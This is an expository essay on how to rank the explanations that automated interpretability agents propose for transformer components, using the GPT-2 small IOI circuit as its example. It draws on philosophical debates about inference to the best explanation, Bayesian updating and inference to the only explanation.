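# Ranking the explanations that automated interpretability agents propose: criteria from inference to the best explanation

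## What interpretability agents explain, and why their explanations need ranking

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, using the numbers inside the network as well as its behaviour. For most of the field's short history, people did this work by hand, one small part of one network at a time, but language models now do a growing share of it. An interpretability agent is a language model that forms hypotheses about what some part of a network does, uses tools to run experiments on that part, and revises its hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a candidate explanation, usually a sentence or two of English. An agent can easily produce several at a time, and often more than one fits everything it has seen so far. Researchers therefore need reasons to prefer one explanation over another.

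### Inside a transformer

The networks under study are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. It then produces a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input are called its activations.

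A layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then brings in a transformed mixture of what those positions hold, mostly from the positions with large weights. Researchers say the head "attends to" the tokens at those positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), associates them mainly with transforming features and retrieving facts.

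Neither kind of component replaces what came before. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later components take as their input. Leaving out some normalisation steps, Barez and colleagues write the work of layer $\ell$ like this:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Because each component adds its output to the stream, one can ask what a single head contributed to the final scores. That contribution is hard to determine, though, because a later component may amplify, cancel or leave unused what an earlier one added.

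Researchers have two standard experiments for finding out what a component does. Ablation removes the component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average, or its value on another input. If the behaviour collapses, the component mattered to it. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from a run on a different input. The change in the output hints at what information the activation carried.

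The natural unit to explain would seem to be the neuron, a single number in an activation vector. Unfortunately many neurons respond strongly to several things that have nothing to do with each other. So researchers look instead for features: directions or units in the activations that stand for something. A common instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ in which only a few entries differ from zero, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{h}$ from that list. In the standard version, training minimises

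$$\|h-\hat{h}\|_2^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Each entry of $z$ is one feature, and an SAE on a single layer may have 16,000 of them. The training objective doesn't take meaning into account, so a researcher or agent has to infer afterwards what a feature stands for, if anything, usually from the texts that activate it.

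A circuit, finally, is a subset of a network's components and connections that, on somebody's account, carries out a given behaviour.

### Mary, John and the drink

The field's stock example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how the model completes unfinished sentences. A typical one runs "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model scored the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. That figure compares only the two names; *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy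 of 79.7% from its own run. The same paper gives good reasons for still using the task: the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is a published circuit to compare against.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads. Duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", attend to the first and record the repetition. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pick up that signal and turn the attention of the name mover heads away from both Johns. The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The full circuit also includes two heads that make the right answer less likely, for reasons Wang and colleagues could only guess at. It also has backup name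 movers, which normally don't copy the name but start to when researchers ablate the regular ones.

### Labels, roles and algorithms

The most modest hypothesis is a label for a feature, such as "fires on 'so far'". One label in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reads "the substring 'white' followed by various words or concepts". A label is a prediction about which texts will activate the feature, and rival labels can differ only slightly. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked at a feature of the model Qwen3-4b that Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, described as responding to English negative contractions in "n't". Their agent tried "won't" and "don't" and got no activation, but the feature did respond to "can't". Any number of sentences containing "can't" would have supported Neuronpedia's label and the narrower label "can't" equally well.

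Two different labels for a feature can both be correct if one describes the inputs that activate it and the other describes its effect on the model's output. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a feature that activates on words for cats and, when amplified, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. "Cat feature" and "cute feature" are both accurate, so there is no need to choose between them. The input and output meanings failed to match in 70.7% of the features for which the researchers had reliable descriptions of both.

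A hypothesis about a component describes its role in some task. For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), the role might be "copies the name that occurs only once". Wang and colleagues supported the copying part with a direct test. They computed what each of the three name mover heads, including 9.9, would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

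An algorithm for a whole circuit is a stronger claim than a set of roles, because it also specifies the order of the steps and the intermediate results the network computes. If GPT-2 small follows the recipe above, some part of it has to detect the repeated "John" before the name movers act, and another part has to pass that information along. Wang and colleagues also describe the task as naming whichever of the two people is not the subject of the last clause. That recipe requires finding a grammatical subject instead of a repeated name, but it gives the same answer on every sentence of the task, so correct answers alone can't show which recipe the network follows.

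### From one-shot labels to agents

Until recently, hypotheses of all these sorts came either from people or from a fixed routine, which Barez and colleagues trace to work by Bills and colleagues in 2023. In this routine, a language model reads the texts that most strongly activate a feature and writes a description, which is then tested on how well it predicts activations on new text. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied the approach at a very large scale, producing labels such as "words related to American football positions". The model in such a pipeline never tests sentences of its own, whereas the agent of Han and colleagues starts from four explanations of each feature and writes new text to test them. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, also maintain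 competing hypotheses and test them against matched controls. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an agent that explains the components of circuits. The agent that Liu and colleagues published in September 2026 chooses experiments on both the input and output ends of a feature. More freedom does not guarantee better explanations. On six published circuit analyses, the agent of Haklay and colleagues reproduced the human explanations about as well as a one-shot system did.

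### Five hypotheses about one head

Haklay and colleagues published part of their agent's log from its study of head 9.9. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, began with attention weights and output scores for ten IOI sentences. In one sentence, where Gregory is the giver, the head put 0.81 of its attention on Joseph, and in another, where Kenneth is the giver, it put 0.87 on Ryan. Each time it also strongly promoted the name it attended to. The agent proposed five hypotheses based on these results. The head might pick out the recipient of a giving action, or it might pick out whoever is not acting, whatever the verb. It might track the first person in phrases of the form "X and Y", or it might merely attend to certain relative positions. Or it might combine the idea of giving with the grammar of a phrase ending in "to".

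The agent offered all five as explanations of the same data. To distinguish between them, it proposed sentences with other verbs ("Sarah talked to"), with the names in the other order, and with a third person. It concluded that the head finds the human recipient of an action but fails for companies and other non-human parties, which is a narrower claim than most of those it started with.

Wang and colleagues had concluded that 9.9 copies the name it attends to, while the S-inhibition heads steer its attention away from the repeated name. The agent attributes both functions to 9.9. It examined each component by itself, but observing 9.9 alone can't show which explanation is right, because the head attends to "Mary" either way. Wang and colleagues patched only the path from the S-inhibition heads into the part of the name movers that determines where the name movers attend, and the right name's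 lead over the wrong one shrank. This result is evidence for their explanation, and the agent's explanation has no comparable support on this point.

The published answer can't reliably settle such disputes, because an agent may agree with it from memory. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 directly, without any experiments, it could recite the IOI circuit down to individual heads. The literature can also be wrong, or right only some of the time. Earlier researchers had described one head in another model, Pythia-160M, as attending to the previous token, but across 150 samples of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42%. For one algorithmic task, researchers have published accounts that contradict each other.

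Ranking does not always produce a single best explanation. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature for which two labels, "coding snippets and equations" and one about medical research, were nearly tied. Their system treats such a feature as polysemantic, meaning that it responds to more than one thing, and reports all the competing labels.

### What the ranking is for

Which hypothesis is better depends on what the researcher wants it for. The hypothesis that is true of the network can differ from the one that best predicts and helps control its behaviour, and both can differ from the one that people can understand and use.

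Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the first aim precise by defining two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's intermediate activations, layer by layer. The two recipes for the IOI task are equal in behavioural faithfulness, but their intermediate steps cannot both match the network's.

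Prediction requires less than this. Someone who only wants to know how GPT-2 small will finish a sentence can use the rule "it names the person who occurs once" without knowing about attention heads, though the rule won't predict the network's mistakes. Control is harder. If an engineer relied on the short explanation and removed the name mover heads to stop the behaviour, the backup heads would partly compensate. Even an accurate explanation may not be enough. Barez and colleagues list as one of the field's open problems that researchers can identify a mechanism and validate it causally, yet still fail to steer the behaviour reliably.

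For human understanding Barez and colleagues propose a measure of its own, the gain in how often people predict the model correctly:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, but they point out that a zip file also compresses data without obviously helping anyone understand it. By either standard, the recipe about repeated names probably beats a list of 26 heads, and it might do so even if the list were more accurate. Barez and colleagues worry about this, writing that current practice rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

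Anyone who ranks hypotheses by a single score has therefore chosen an aim, perhaps without noticing. Some criteria are harder to judge because they clearly serve one aim and may or may not serve another. For example, a short hypothesis is easier to understand than a long one, but philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether its shortness is also a reason to believe it.

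## Inference to the best explanation and its critics

That disagreement is part of a larger one about inference to the best explanation (IBE), the practice of believing or at least favouring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than its rivals. People, including scientists, reason this way constantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), by Igor Douven, who has defended the practice, gives an everyday example. Someone who finds crumbs, jam and an empty milk carton on the kitchen table in the morning will conclude that a housemate had a midnight snack, although a burglar might have stopped to eat. In the 19th century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each thought that an undiscovered planet would explain this better than a failure of the theory, and astronomers soon found Neptune.

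An interpretability agent that examines a few attention patterns and picks the hypothesis that best explains them is using inference to the best explanation (IBE). Critics of IBE accept that people reason this way, but question whether explaining the evidence well is any reason to think a hypothesis is true.

### From Peirce to Lipton

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction", which many philosophers now use as another name for IBE. Peirce's own version was weaker, holding only that if a hypothesis would make a surprising fact a matter of course, there is reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains that he had in mind the stage at which scientists form hypotheses, before they test them by deducing consequences and checking them.

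Peirce's schema gives no way to choose between rival explanations. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, illustrates this with a burning object that goes out in a vacuum. On Lavoisier's theory, burning means combining with oxygen, and a vacuum has none. On the older phlogiston theory, a burning object gives off a substance into the surrounding air, and a vacuum has no air to receive it. The two theories contradict each other, but each makes the result a matter of course.

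Gilbert Harman, who named inference to the best explanation (IBE) in 1965, added a comparison between hypotheses. The reasoner starts from the premise that one hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other would, and concludes that this hypothesis is true. The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation* quotes a stricter remark from the same passage, that one must first be able to reject all the alternatives. Harman presumed that a better explanation would be simpler, more plausible, or less ad hoc, or would explain more.

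Peter Lipton, whose book on IBE is the standard defence, distinguished two meanings of "best" explanation: the likeliest, which is the one most probably true, and the "loveliest", which would give the most understanding if it were true. An explanation can be likely without being lovely. For example, "Head 9.9 helps GPT-2 small produce the right name" is almost certainly true but explains almost nothing. Lipton saw that advice to infer the likeliest explanation would be empty, because a rule of inference is supposed to help people work out what is likely. He therefore claimed that loveliness is a guide to likeliness, and most criticism of IBE concerns that link.

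A careful version of the rule has four steps:

1. Gather candidate explanations of the evidence. They have to be real competitors, so that at most one is true. "Cat feature" and "cute feature", which describe two ends of the same feature, would not count.
2. Discard any candidate that the evidence or background knowledge has already refuted, and any that would not explain the evidence even if it were true.
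3. Rank the rest by how well each would explain the evidence if true.
4. Accept the winner only if it is good enough in its own right and clearly ahead of the runner-up.

Philosophers have proposed two repairs to the last step of Harman's rule. Lipton and Alan Musgrave added the requirement that the best explanation also be good enough, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has a criterion for "good enough". Dellsén argued in 2017 that when the best explanation is only slightly ahead, one should believe only what the top few candidates have in common. For example, if the two leading hypotheses about an attention head agree that it copies a name but disagree about how it chooses the name, one may believe only that it copies a name.

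### A bad lot, and theories nobody has thought of

Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of IBE, objected in 1989 that a ranking compares only the candidates somebody has proposed. If the true explanation is not among them, the winner is "the best of a bad lot". Trusting the winner requires assuming that people tend to include the best possible explanation among the few they think of, and van Fraassen saw no reason to believe that.

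For example, the agent that studied head 9.9 proposed five hypotheses, none of which was the explanation that Wang and colleagues had published. It could not have selected that explanation, however well it ranked the five.

Adding "none of the above" to the list of candidates guarantees that the list contains a truth, but this option predicts nothing in particular, so nobody can judge how well it explains the evidence. A better reply is to draw a weaker conclusion. Harman's rule moves from a comparative premise (this is the best of those considered) to an absolute conclusion (this is true). Theo Kuipers proposed making the conclusion comparative too, so that if one hypothesis explains the evidence better than the others, we infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are. This avoids the objection that the list may leave out the truth, but it never allows us to conclude that a hypothesis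 is true. Requiring the best explanation to be good enough helps less than it seems to, since a false explanation can be a very good one.

Kyle Stanford used the history of science to develop this worry in a 2006 book on "unconceived alternatives". Serious rivals to a theory, ones later scientists would accept, may exist without anyone having thought of them. Physicists around 1850 had excellent evidence for Newton's theory of gravity and no idea of general relativity, which also fitted that evidence. Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, agrees that unconsidered alternatives undermine support for a theory, but replies that scientists can often map out the possible alternatives systematically. Physicists have done this for gravity with a framework that describes a space of theories by a few measurable parameters and principles. One precise experiment can then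 exclude every theory in a region of that space, including theories nobody has written down.

How well that reply works depends on whether such a map exists. One can list the options for a small, well-defined question about a network, such as which of two positions an attention head reads from. But the candidate answers to "what does this feature stand for?" are all the descriptions that English allows.

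### The virtues inside Bayes' rule

Many philosophers prefer to describe the whole business in terms of probability. For two rival hypotheses and an observation $O$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid O)}{P(H_2\mid O)}=\frac{P(O\mid H_1)}{P(O\mid H_2)}\times\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The last fraction is the ratio of the priors, the probabilities of the hypotheses before the observation. The middle fraction is the ratio of the likelihoods, the probabilities of the observation if each hypothesis is true. Their product is the ratio of the posteriors, the probabilities one should assign to the hypotheses after the observation.

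Suppose an agent is labelling the feature that Neuronpedia described as responding to contractions in "n't", and initially considers that label three times as probable as the narrower "can't". It then tests "won't", and the feature does not activate. If this result has a probability of 0.95 under the narrow label and 0.10 under the broad one, the odds become $9.5 \times \tfrac{1}{3}$, or about 3 to 1 in favour of the narrow label. If the feature also fails to activate on "don't", with the same likelihoods, the odds rise to about 30 to 1. Testing "can't" again would not have changed the odds, because both labels predict activation.

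Much of what people admire in explanations fits into the formula, although none of its terms refers to explanation. A hypothesis that makes a surprising observation unsurprising has a high likelihood, and one that agrees with what people already know has a high prior. Leah Henderson's *Bayesianism and Inference to the Best Explanation* (2014) argues that the considerations behind IBE show up in the likelihoods, given priors that a Bayesian might well adopt independently of IBE. On this view, IBE and Bayesianism largely capture the same thing. Dellsén sees explanatory reasoning as a set of strategies that approximate reasoning with probabilities. That would make it useful to people, and presumably to language models, when they have to compare English sentences whose likelihoods nobody can calculate.

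The probabilistic version also avoids a contradiction that can arise when someone infers the best explanation at two levels. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d*, a recent paper on belief and explanation, retells an example by Nevin Climenhaga with four urns of four balls each. The first urn holds only white balls, the second holds two black ones, the third holds three, and the fourth holds only black. A coin toss selects a pair of urns (heads for the first and fourth, tails for the second and third), a second toss selects one of the pair, and somebody draws a black ball from it. The fourth urn best explains the black ball, because it made that result certain. Tails is the better explanation at the level of the first toss, because it gave black a probability of 5/8, compared with 1/2 after heads. But the fourth urn can be selected only after heads, so accepting both explanations is contradictory.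 The probabilities given the black ball are consistent, with 44% for the fourth urn, more than for any other single urn, and 56% for tails. An agent that explains an attention head and then, separately, the circuit around it could make the same mistake.

If IBE only approximates Bayes' rule, anyone who could do the calculation could dispense with it, and several philosophers complain that this makes it uninteresting. A more practical problem is that ranking hypotheses purely by probability favours the vaguest ones. The hypothesis that smoking causes cancer because certain chemicals damage DNA in lung cells explains far more than the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer, but it cannot be more probable, because it entails the simpler hypothesis. Similarly, "9.9 copies a name" must be at least as probable as any fuller explanation that includes it.

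Van Fraassen argued against IBE in general on the grounds that better explanations are more informative, and more informative theories have more ways of being false. This is clearly right when one hypothesis extends another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that it is not at all obvious for rival hypotheses when neither contains the other. Ranking by probability therefore makes most sense among incompatible hypotheses with about the same amount of detail.

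Priors are also a difficulty. Lipton advised Bayesians to let explanatory considerations guide their priors, but on the mainstream view any consistent set of priors is as good as another. The same encyclopedia entry describes a neighbour who, for no reason, gives the best explanation an even higher prior than an admirer of IBE does, and raises the question of what this neighbour is supposed to change. Jonathan Weisberg and others answer that some priors are objectively correct and that explanatory considerations help to determine them, but Weisberg admits that the proposal does not yet go very far. Two agents with the same data and different priors can still rank explanations differently without either breaking a rule.

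### A bonus for good explanations

The most direct way to give explanation a role beyond Bayes' rule is to update by the rule and then raise the probability of the best explanation a little further. Van Fraassen argued that anyone with such a policy can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens.

Suppose someone gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.6 conditional on an experiment succeeding, but plans to raise it to 0.7 if the experiment does succeed, because the hypothesis would explain the success so well. A bookmaker who knows the plan buys a bet from this person for 60 cents. The bet pays a dollar if the hypothesis is true, but is cancelled and refunded if the experiment fails. If the experiment succeeds, the bookmaker sells an identical bet back for 70 cents. The two bets cancel out, so the person loses 10 cents whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the person thinks success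 and failure are equally probable, a side bet that pays 5 cents on success and costs 5 cents on failure also looks fair. With the side bet added, the person loses 5 cents whether the experiment succeeds or fails, even though each bet seemed fair to them when they made it.

Douven replies that a rule which loses bets may have compensating advantages. In studies by Douven and others, some rules with an explanatory bonus reached a high probability for the true hypothesis faster than Bayes' rule did. Douven also argues that a person's rule for changing beliefs leads to losing bets only in combination with their rules for deciding which bets to take, and has described a consistent package that includes a bonus. Most philosophers who work on the question seem unconvinced; *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* lists five who regard the incoherence as sufficient reason to reject the bonus.

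The speed result is the more interesting reply for anyone who has to rank hypotheses with little data. It is much less attractive when another experiment takes a few seconds, because Bayes' rule will soon do just as well.

### Whether explaining the evidence adds to it

A more radical objection came in 2013 from William Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*. Let $H$ be a hypothesis, $O$ an observation, and EXPL the statement that $H$ would explain $O$ if both were true. Their thesis is that

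$$P(H\mid O\ \&\ \mathrm{EXPL})=P(H\mid O)$$

Once one has taken the observation into account, in other words, learning that the hypothesis would explain it should change nothing.

Roche and Sober give the example of someone who gets lung cancer after the age of 50. A good estimate of the probability that this person had smoked at least 10,000 cigarettes before 50 comes from looking at many such patients and counting the heavy smokers. Roche and Sober say that the estimate should stay the same when we add that the smoking, if it took place, would explain the cancer, since the proportion of heavy smokers among the patients has not changed. They argue that the same reasoning applies to priors, because a prior is usually the posterior from an earlier update.

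Critics of inference to the best explanation can accept that evidence distinguishes a causal explanation from its rivals. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. If so, persuading people to quit would not change cancer rates, whereas it would lower them if smoking is the cause. Cancer rates after people quit are therefore ordinary evidence for choosing between the two hypotheses, and neither needs extra credit for how well it explains the original correlation.

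Climenhaga (2017), in *How Explanation Guides Confirmation*, replies that the frequencies support predictions only with the help of explanation. If smoking and cancer had no connection, so that neither caused the other and nothing caused both, the recorded correlation would be a coincidence and would give no reason to expect the next smoker to be at greater risk than anyone else. So the data support a prediction about a new case only because they also make some connection probable. Learning for certain that there is a connection should then raise the probability of the prediction further, contrary to the equation.

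Kevin McCain and Ted Poston are willing to grant the equation, but they think an explanation makes a probability more resilient. Suppose 600 of 1,000 heavy smokers in a sample have cancer, and then 100 healthy smokers are added. The bare frequency falls from 0.6 to about 0.55. They argue that someone who also knows that smoking causes cancer should stay closer to 0.6. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* builds on this idea and proposes that a justified belief needs a probability that is both high and stable.

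Roche and Sober replied in *Is explanatoriness a guide to confirmation?* that Climenhaga's case is slightly different from theirs. Lange (2023) maintains in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation* that Roche and Sober's argument fails. Cabrera argues in *Why It's Irrelevant Whether Explanatoriness Is Evidentially Irrelevant* that IBE and Bayesianism could be compatible even if the argument succeeds.

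Climenhaga's reply seems right, but it does little to support Lipton's view. It applies equally whether smoking causes cancer, cancer causes smoking or a gene causes both, so it gives no reason to prefer the loveliest of these hypotheses. The effect also shrinks as data accumulate, because both probabilities approach the observed frequency. Resilience is primarily a property of predictions about individual smokers, and extending it to the explanatory hypothesis requires a further argument. Someone ranking rival hypotheses can therefore accept both replies and still have no grounds for giving explanatory quality any weight beyond that of the evidence.

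### Best if true, or most virtuous

Most accounts of IBE, including Harman's, assume that the explanation that would be best if true also has the most virtues, such as simplicity, scope and prior plausibility. Elliott denies this in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism* (2021).

One of Elliott's cases concerns Uri Geller, an illusionist who said he had paranormal powers. When Geller appeared on the *Tonight Show* in 1973, the host had prepared the props on the advice of the magician James Randi so that no ordinary trick would work, and nothing paranormal happened. One explanation is that Geller has no powers. Another, which Geller gave, is that he has them but was having an off night. The second is a textbook ad hoc explanation, and only the first is believable. But the two are equally good if true, because if Geller really had powers that fail on some nights, we would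 understand his failure as well as we would if he had none.

Elliott finds the same pattern with plausibility. Some creationists explain why distant stars are visible in a universe under 10,000 years old by saying that light used to travel much faster. If true, this would explain the starlight perfectly well. The reason to reject it is its conflict with nearly everything else people know about the universe. Elliott concludes that people should keep choosing theories by their virtues, but stop justifying this by saying that virtuous theories would explain better.

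These verdicts rest on a sense of how deeply one would understand something, which a defender of Lipton could dispute. But the defender would need a measure of depth that favours the believable explanation in each case without relying on its plausibility, and that looks hard to find. The distinction between depth and plausibility matters when a language model is the judge. "Which of these would best explain the data if it were true?" is a different question from "Which of these is the simplest and most plausible account of the data?", and a prompt that combines them leaves the judge to choose which one to answer.

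### The only explanation left

Woodward sees the same gap between explanation and the virtues as Elliott does. Elliott still treats the virtues as guides to truth, but Woodward thinks that simplicity and unification, at least as philosophers usually describe them, are guides to neither truth nor good explanation. Woodward also thinks that IBE is not a legitimate form of inference.

On Woodward's account, to explain something is to say what it depends on, and so to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A hypothesis that would answer more of these questions is more valuable if it is true, but that is no reason to think it is true. General relativity would have explained the facts known in the early 19th century better than Newton's theory did, but those facts gave nobody at the time a stronger reason to believe it. Woodward compares this with prediction.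 A method that could forecast important events from very little information would be extremely valuable if accurate, but nobody would infer from its value that it is accurate.

The same goes for added detail. Suppose people who take aspirin report that their headaches go away. "Aspirin relieves headaches by mechanism M" would explain more than "aspirin relieves headaches", but the reports provide no evidence for M, so that evidence has to come from somewhere else.

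What Woodward recommends is inference to the only explanation (IOE), in a form that follows the philosopher Alexander Bird:

1. The phenomenon has some explanation.
2. The hypotheses $h_1,\ldots,h_n$ are the only potential explanations of it.
3. Evidence, often together with established theory, rules out all of them except $h_n$.
4. Therefore $h_n$ explains the phenomenon, and one should accept it.

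Under this scheme, a hypothesis's ability to explain the phenomenon is still a reason to add it to the list of candidates and test it, much as Peirce held. Only independent evidence can then rule out its rivals.

Defenders and critics of inference to the best explanation (IBE) cite the same episodes in the history of science as support. J. J. Thomson showed that electric and magnetic forces deflect cathode rays just as they would deflect negatively charged bodies, and wrote that he could "see no escape from the conclusion" that the rays were charged particles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as IBE. Woodward points to Thomson's wording, which sounds as if he had run out of alternatives. Darwin similarly argued that traits without a function refute divine creation, not merely that divine creation explains them less well.

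Woodward's plainest example is a correlation between $X$ and $Y$, where $Y$ is known not to cause $X$. Either $X$ causes $Y$, or some third thing causes both. The first explanation is simpler, so anyone who ranks explanations by simplicity would have to favour it, but no competent scientist would accept it on that basis alone. Scientists usually run a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets $X$. A hidden common cause is then very unlikely to produce the correlation, so one experiment rules out all the common-cause explanations at once, including those nobody has named.

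Woodward counts a rival as ruled out if the evidence makes it highly improbable, even without logically refuting it. When every rival is ruled out this way, IOE comes close to the Bayesian comparison of likelihoods. He also allows a theory to hold only within some domain, as Newton's does for weak gravity and low speeds. Its competitors are then the hypotheses that differ from it about what depends on what within that domain. Without this restriction, any successor theory that nobody has yet conceived would undermine the second premise.

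That premise remains the weak point, because someone has to be confident that the list of hypotheses is complete. Woodward also grants that in some cases the evidence needed to decide between the surviving hypotheses will never be available. Bird thinks people can still use IBE to judge which survivor is more plausible. Woodward denies this, which leaves people with no way to rank two surviving hypotheses. That is tolerable for a scientist who can run another experiment, and may even be useful discipline, but it is less tolerable for someone who must act on one of the hypotheses tomorrow.

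### Ranking hypotheses about a network

Researchers studying a network are unusually well placed to run that other experiment. They can give GPT-2 small any sentence, set almost any activation to a value they choose, and repeat the run exactly, whereas Adams and Leverrier could not manipulate Uranus.

Trying sentences with other verbs takes almost no effort, which weakens the case for accepting a hypothesis because it is lovely, Lipton's term for an explanation that would give a lot of insight if it were true. Some of the agent's five hypotheses about head 9.9 are lovelier than others, and a follower of Lipton might have picked one after the first ten sentences. Loveliness is better used here to decide what to test first. Anyone who does stop early under the four-step rule should report how far ahead of the others the chosen hypothesis was.

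Van Fraassen's and Stanford's objections apply just as much when tests are easy to run, because a test can eliminate only hypotheses that somebody has formulated, or classes of hypotheses that somebody has described. If five explanations were ranked, an honest report would call the winner "the best of the five considered" and reserve some probability for an explanation nobody has proposed. Whenever the evidence is surprising under every candidate, it is also worth checking whether the list may be missing the right explanation.

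A Bayesian would have the agent write down, before each experiment, how probable each result is under each hypothesis. This is tedious and the numbers will be rough, but it reveals experiments that cannot change the ranking because every hypothesis predicts the same result. It also makes it harder to decide afterwards that a favourite hypothesis had predicted the outcome. Someone persuaded by Roche and Sober would add only that a hypothesis gets credit for the results it predicted and no extra credit for explaining them. A follower of Elliott could still count simplicity or plausibility, but as considerations in their own right.

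Woodward's standard is the most demanding and the one that suits a network best. The patching experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates it. The result counts against the hypothesis that head 9.9 finds the right name without help, however elegant that hypothesis may be. An agent working to this standard would keep looking for such experiments until only one hypothesis was left, or until it could find no further test for which the remaining hypotheses predicted different results. In the second case, it would have to report more than one hypothesis.

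## How agents generate and test hypotheses

How many hypotheses an agent ends up with depends on which ones it thought of and which experiments it ran. A ranking can't include a hypothesis that nobody proposed, so the top-ranked one may be only the best of a bad lot, as van Fraassen objected. A ranking is also of little use if every hypothesis on the list would have passed every test.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent of this kind, for studying vision models. MAIA is a model that handles both text and images, with tools for creating and editing images and for finding the images that most strongly activate part of another network. It answers users' questions by repeatedly forming hypotheses and testing them with experiments, as two systems from 2026 do for the components of language models.

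### Several hypotheses at a time

Haklay and colleagues' agent examines one component at a time, starting from 20 sentences that illustrate a task. In each round it analyses the latest results, lists three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes new experiments, stating the purpose of each. Once it settles on an explanation, it writes a short final description. It averaged 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls per component.

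One tool returns a head's attention weights at a chosen position. Another, the logit lens, takes a vector $h$ from the middle of the network and treats it as if it had come out of the last layer:

$$p=\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h))$$

LN is the network's final normalisation step, $W_U$ turns the result into one logit per token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. When applied to a head's output, the lens shows which tokens that output favours. The third main tool is activation patching, and the agent can write its own sentence pairs for it.

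Only patching interferes with the network. The other two tools show where a head attends and which tokens its output resembles, and either can suggest a role that the head doesn't have. The agent must therefore use patching, and its instructions include a request for experiments that could refine or falsify its hypotheses.

Even so, an agent's experiments can fail to separate competing explanations. In most of the agent's IOI test sentences that Haklay and colleagues printed, the person acting is also the person whose name occurs twice. In "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", Michael is both the one who isn't acting and the one whose name occurs once, so changing the verb cannot show which of these facts the network uses. One sentence, "David and Lisa met David's friend. Lisa gave", does separate them because both names occur twice. A network that picks out the unrepeated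 name would have no candidate here, while one that picks out the person not acting should still predict David.

### Published answers as a yardstick

To evaluate the agent's explanations, Haklay and colleagues compared them with six circuit analyses by human researchers. Two concern the IOI task, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The others cover predicting a later year than the one in the sentence, completing acronyms, recalling the colour of an object, and keeping track of which object is in which box. As the judge, GPT-5 had to match each of the agent's explanations to one of the human descriptions for that circuit.

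The one-shot system, which did about as well as the agent, saw the same kinds of results for ten sentences but could not request more. Haklay and colleagues regard the agent's ability to test its ideas as a real advantage that earns no credit when only final answers are compared. They may be right, but the comparison is also rather lenient, because the circuit that handles years has only two human descriptions, one for all the attention heads and one for all the MLP layers. A vague explanation could easily match the right one.

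The human descriptions aren't always accurate either. In the study of the boxes task in LLaMA-7B, 40 heads share a single description, that they find the right object and copy it. Haklay and colleagues checked each head on 500 examples. Head 15.5 attended most to the right object in 90% of them, but head 14.13 did so in only 2%. The output of head 24.5 favoured a wrong object from the text 66% of the time. An agent that correctly described either of the last two heads would lose marks for it.

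### Remembering, guessing and using the evidence

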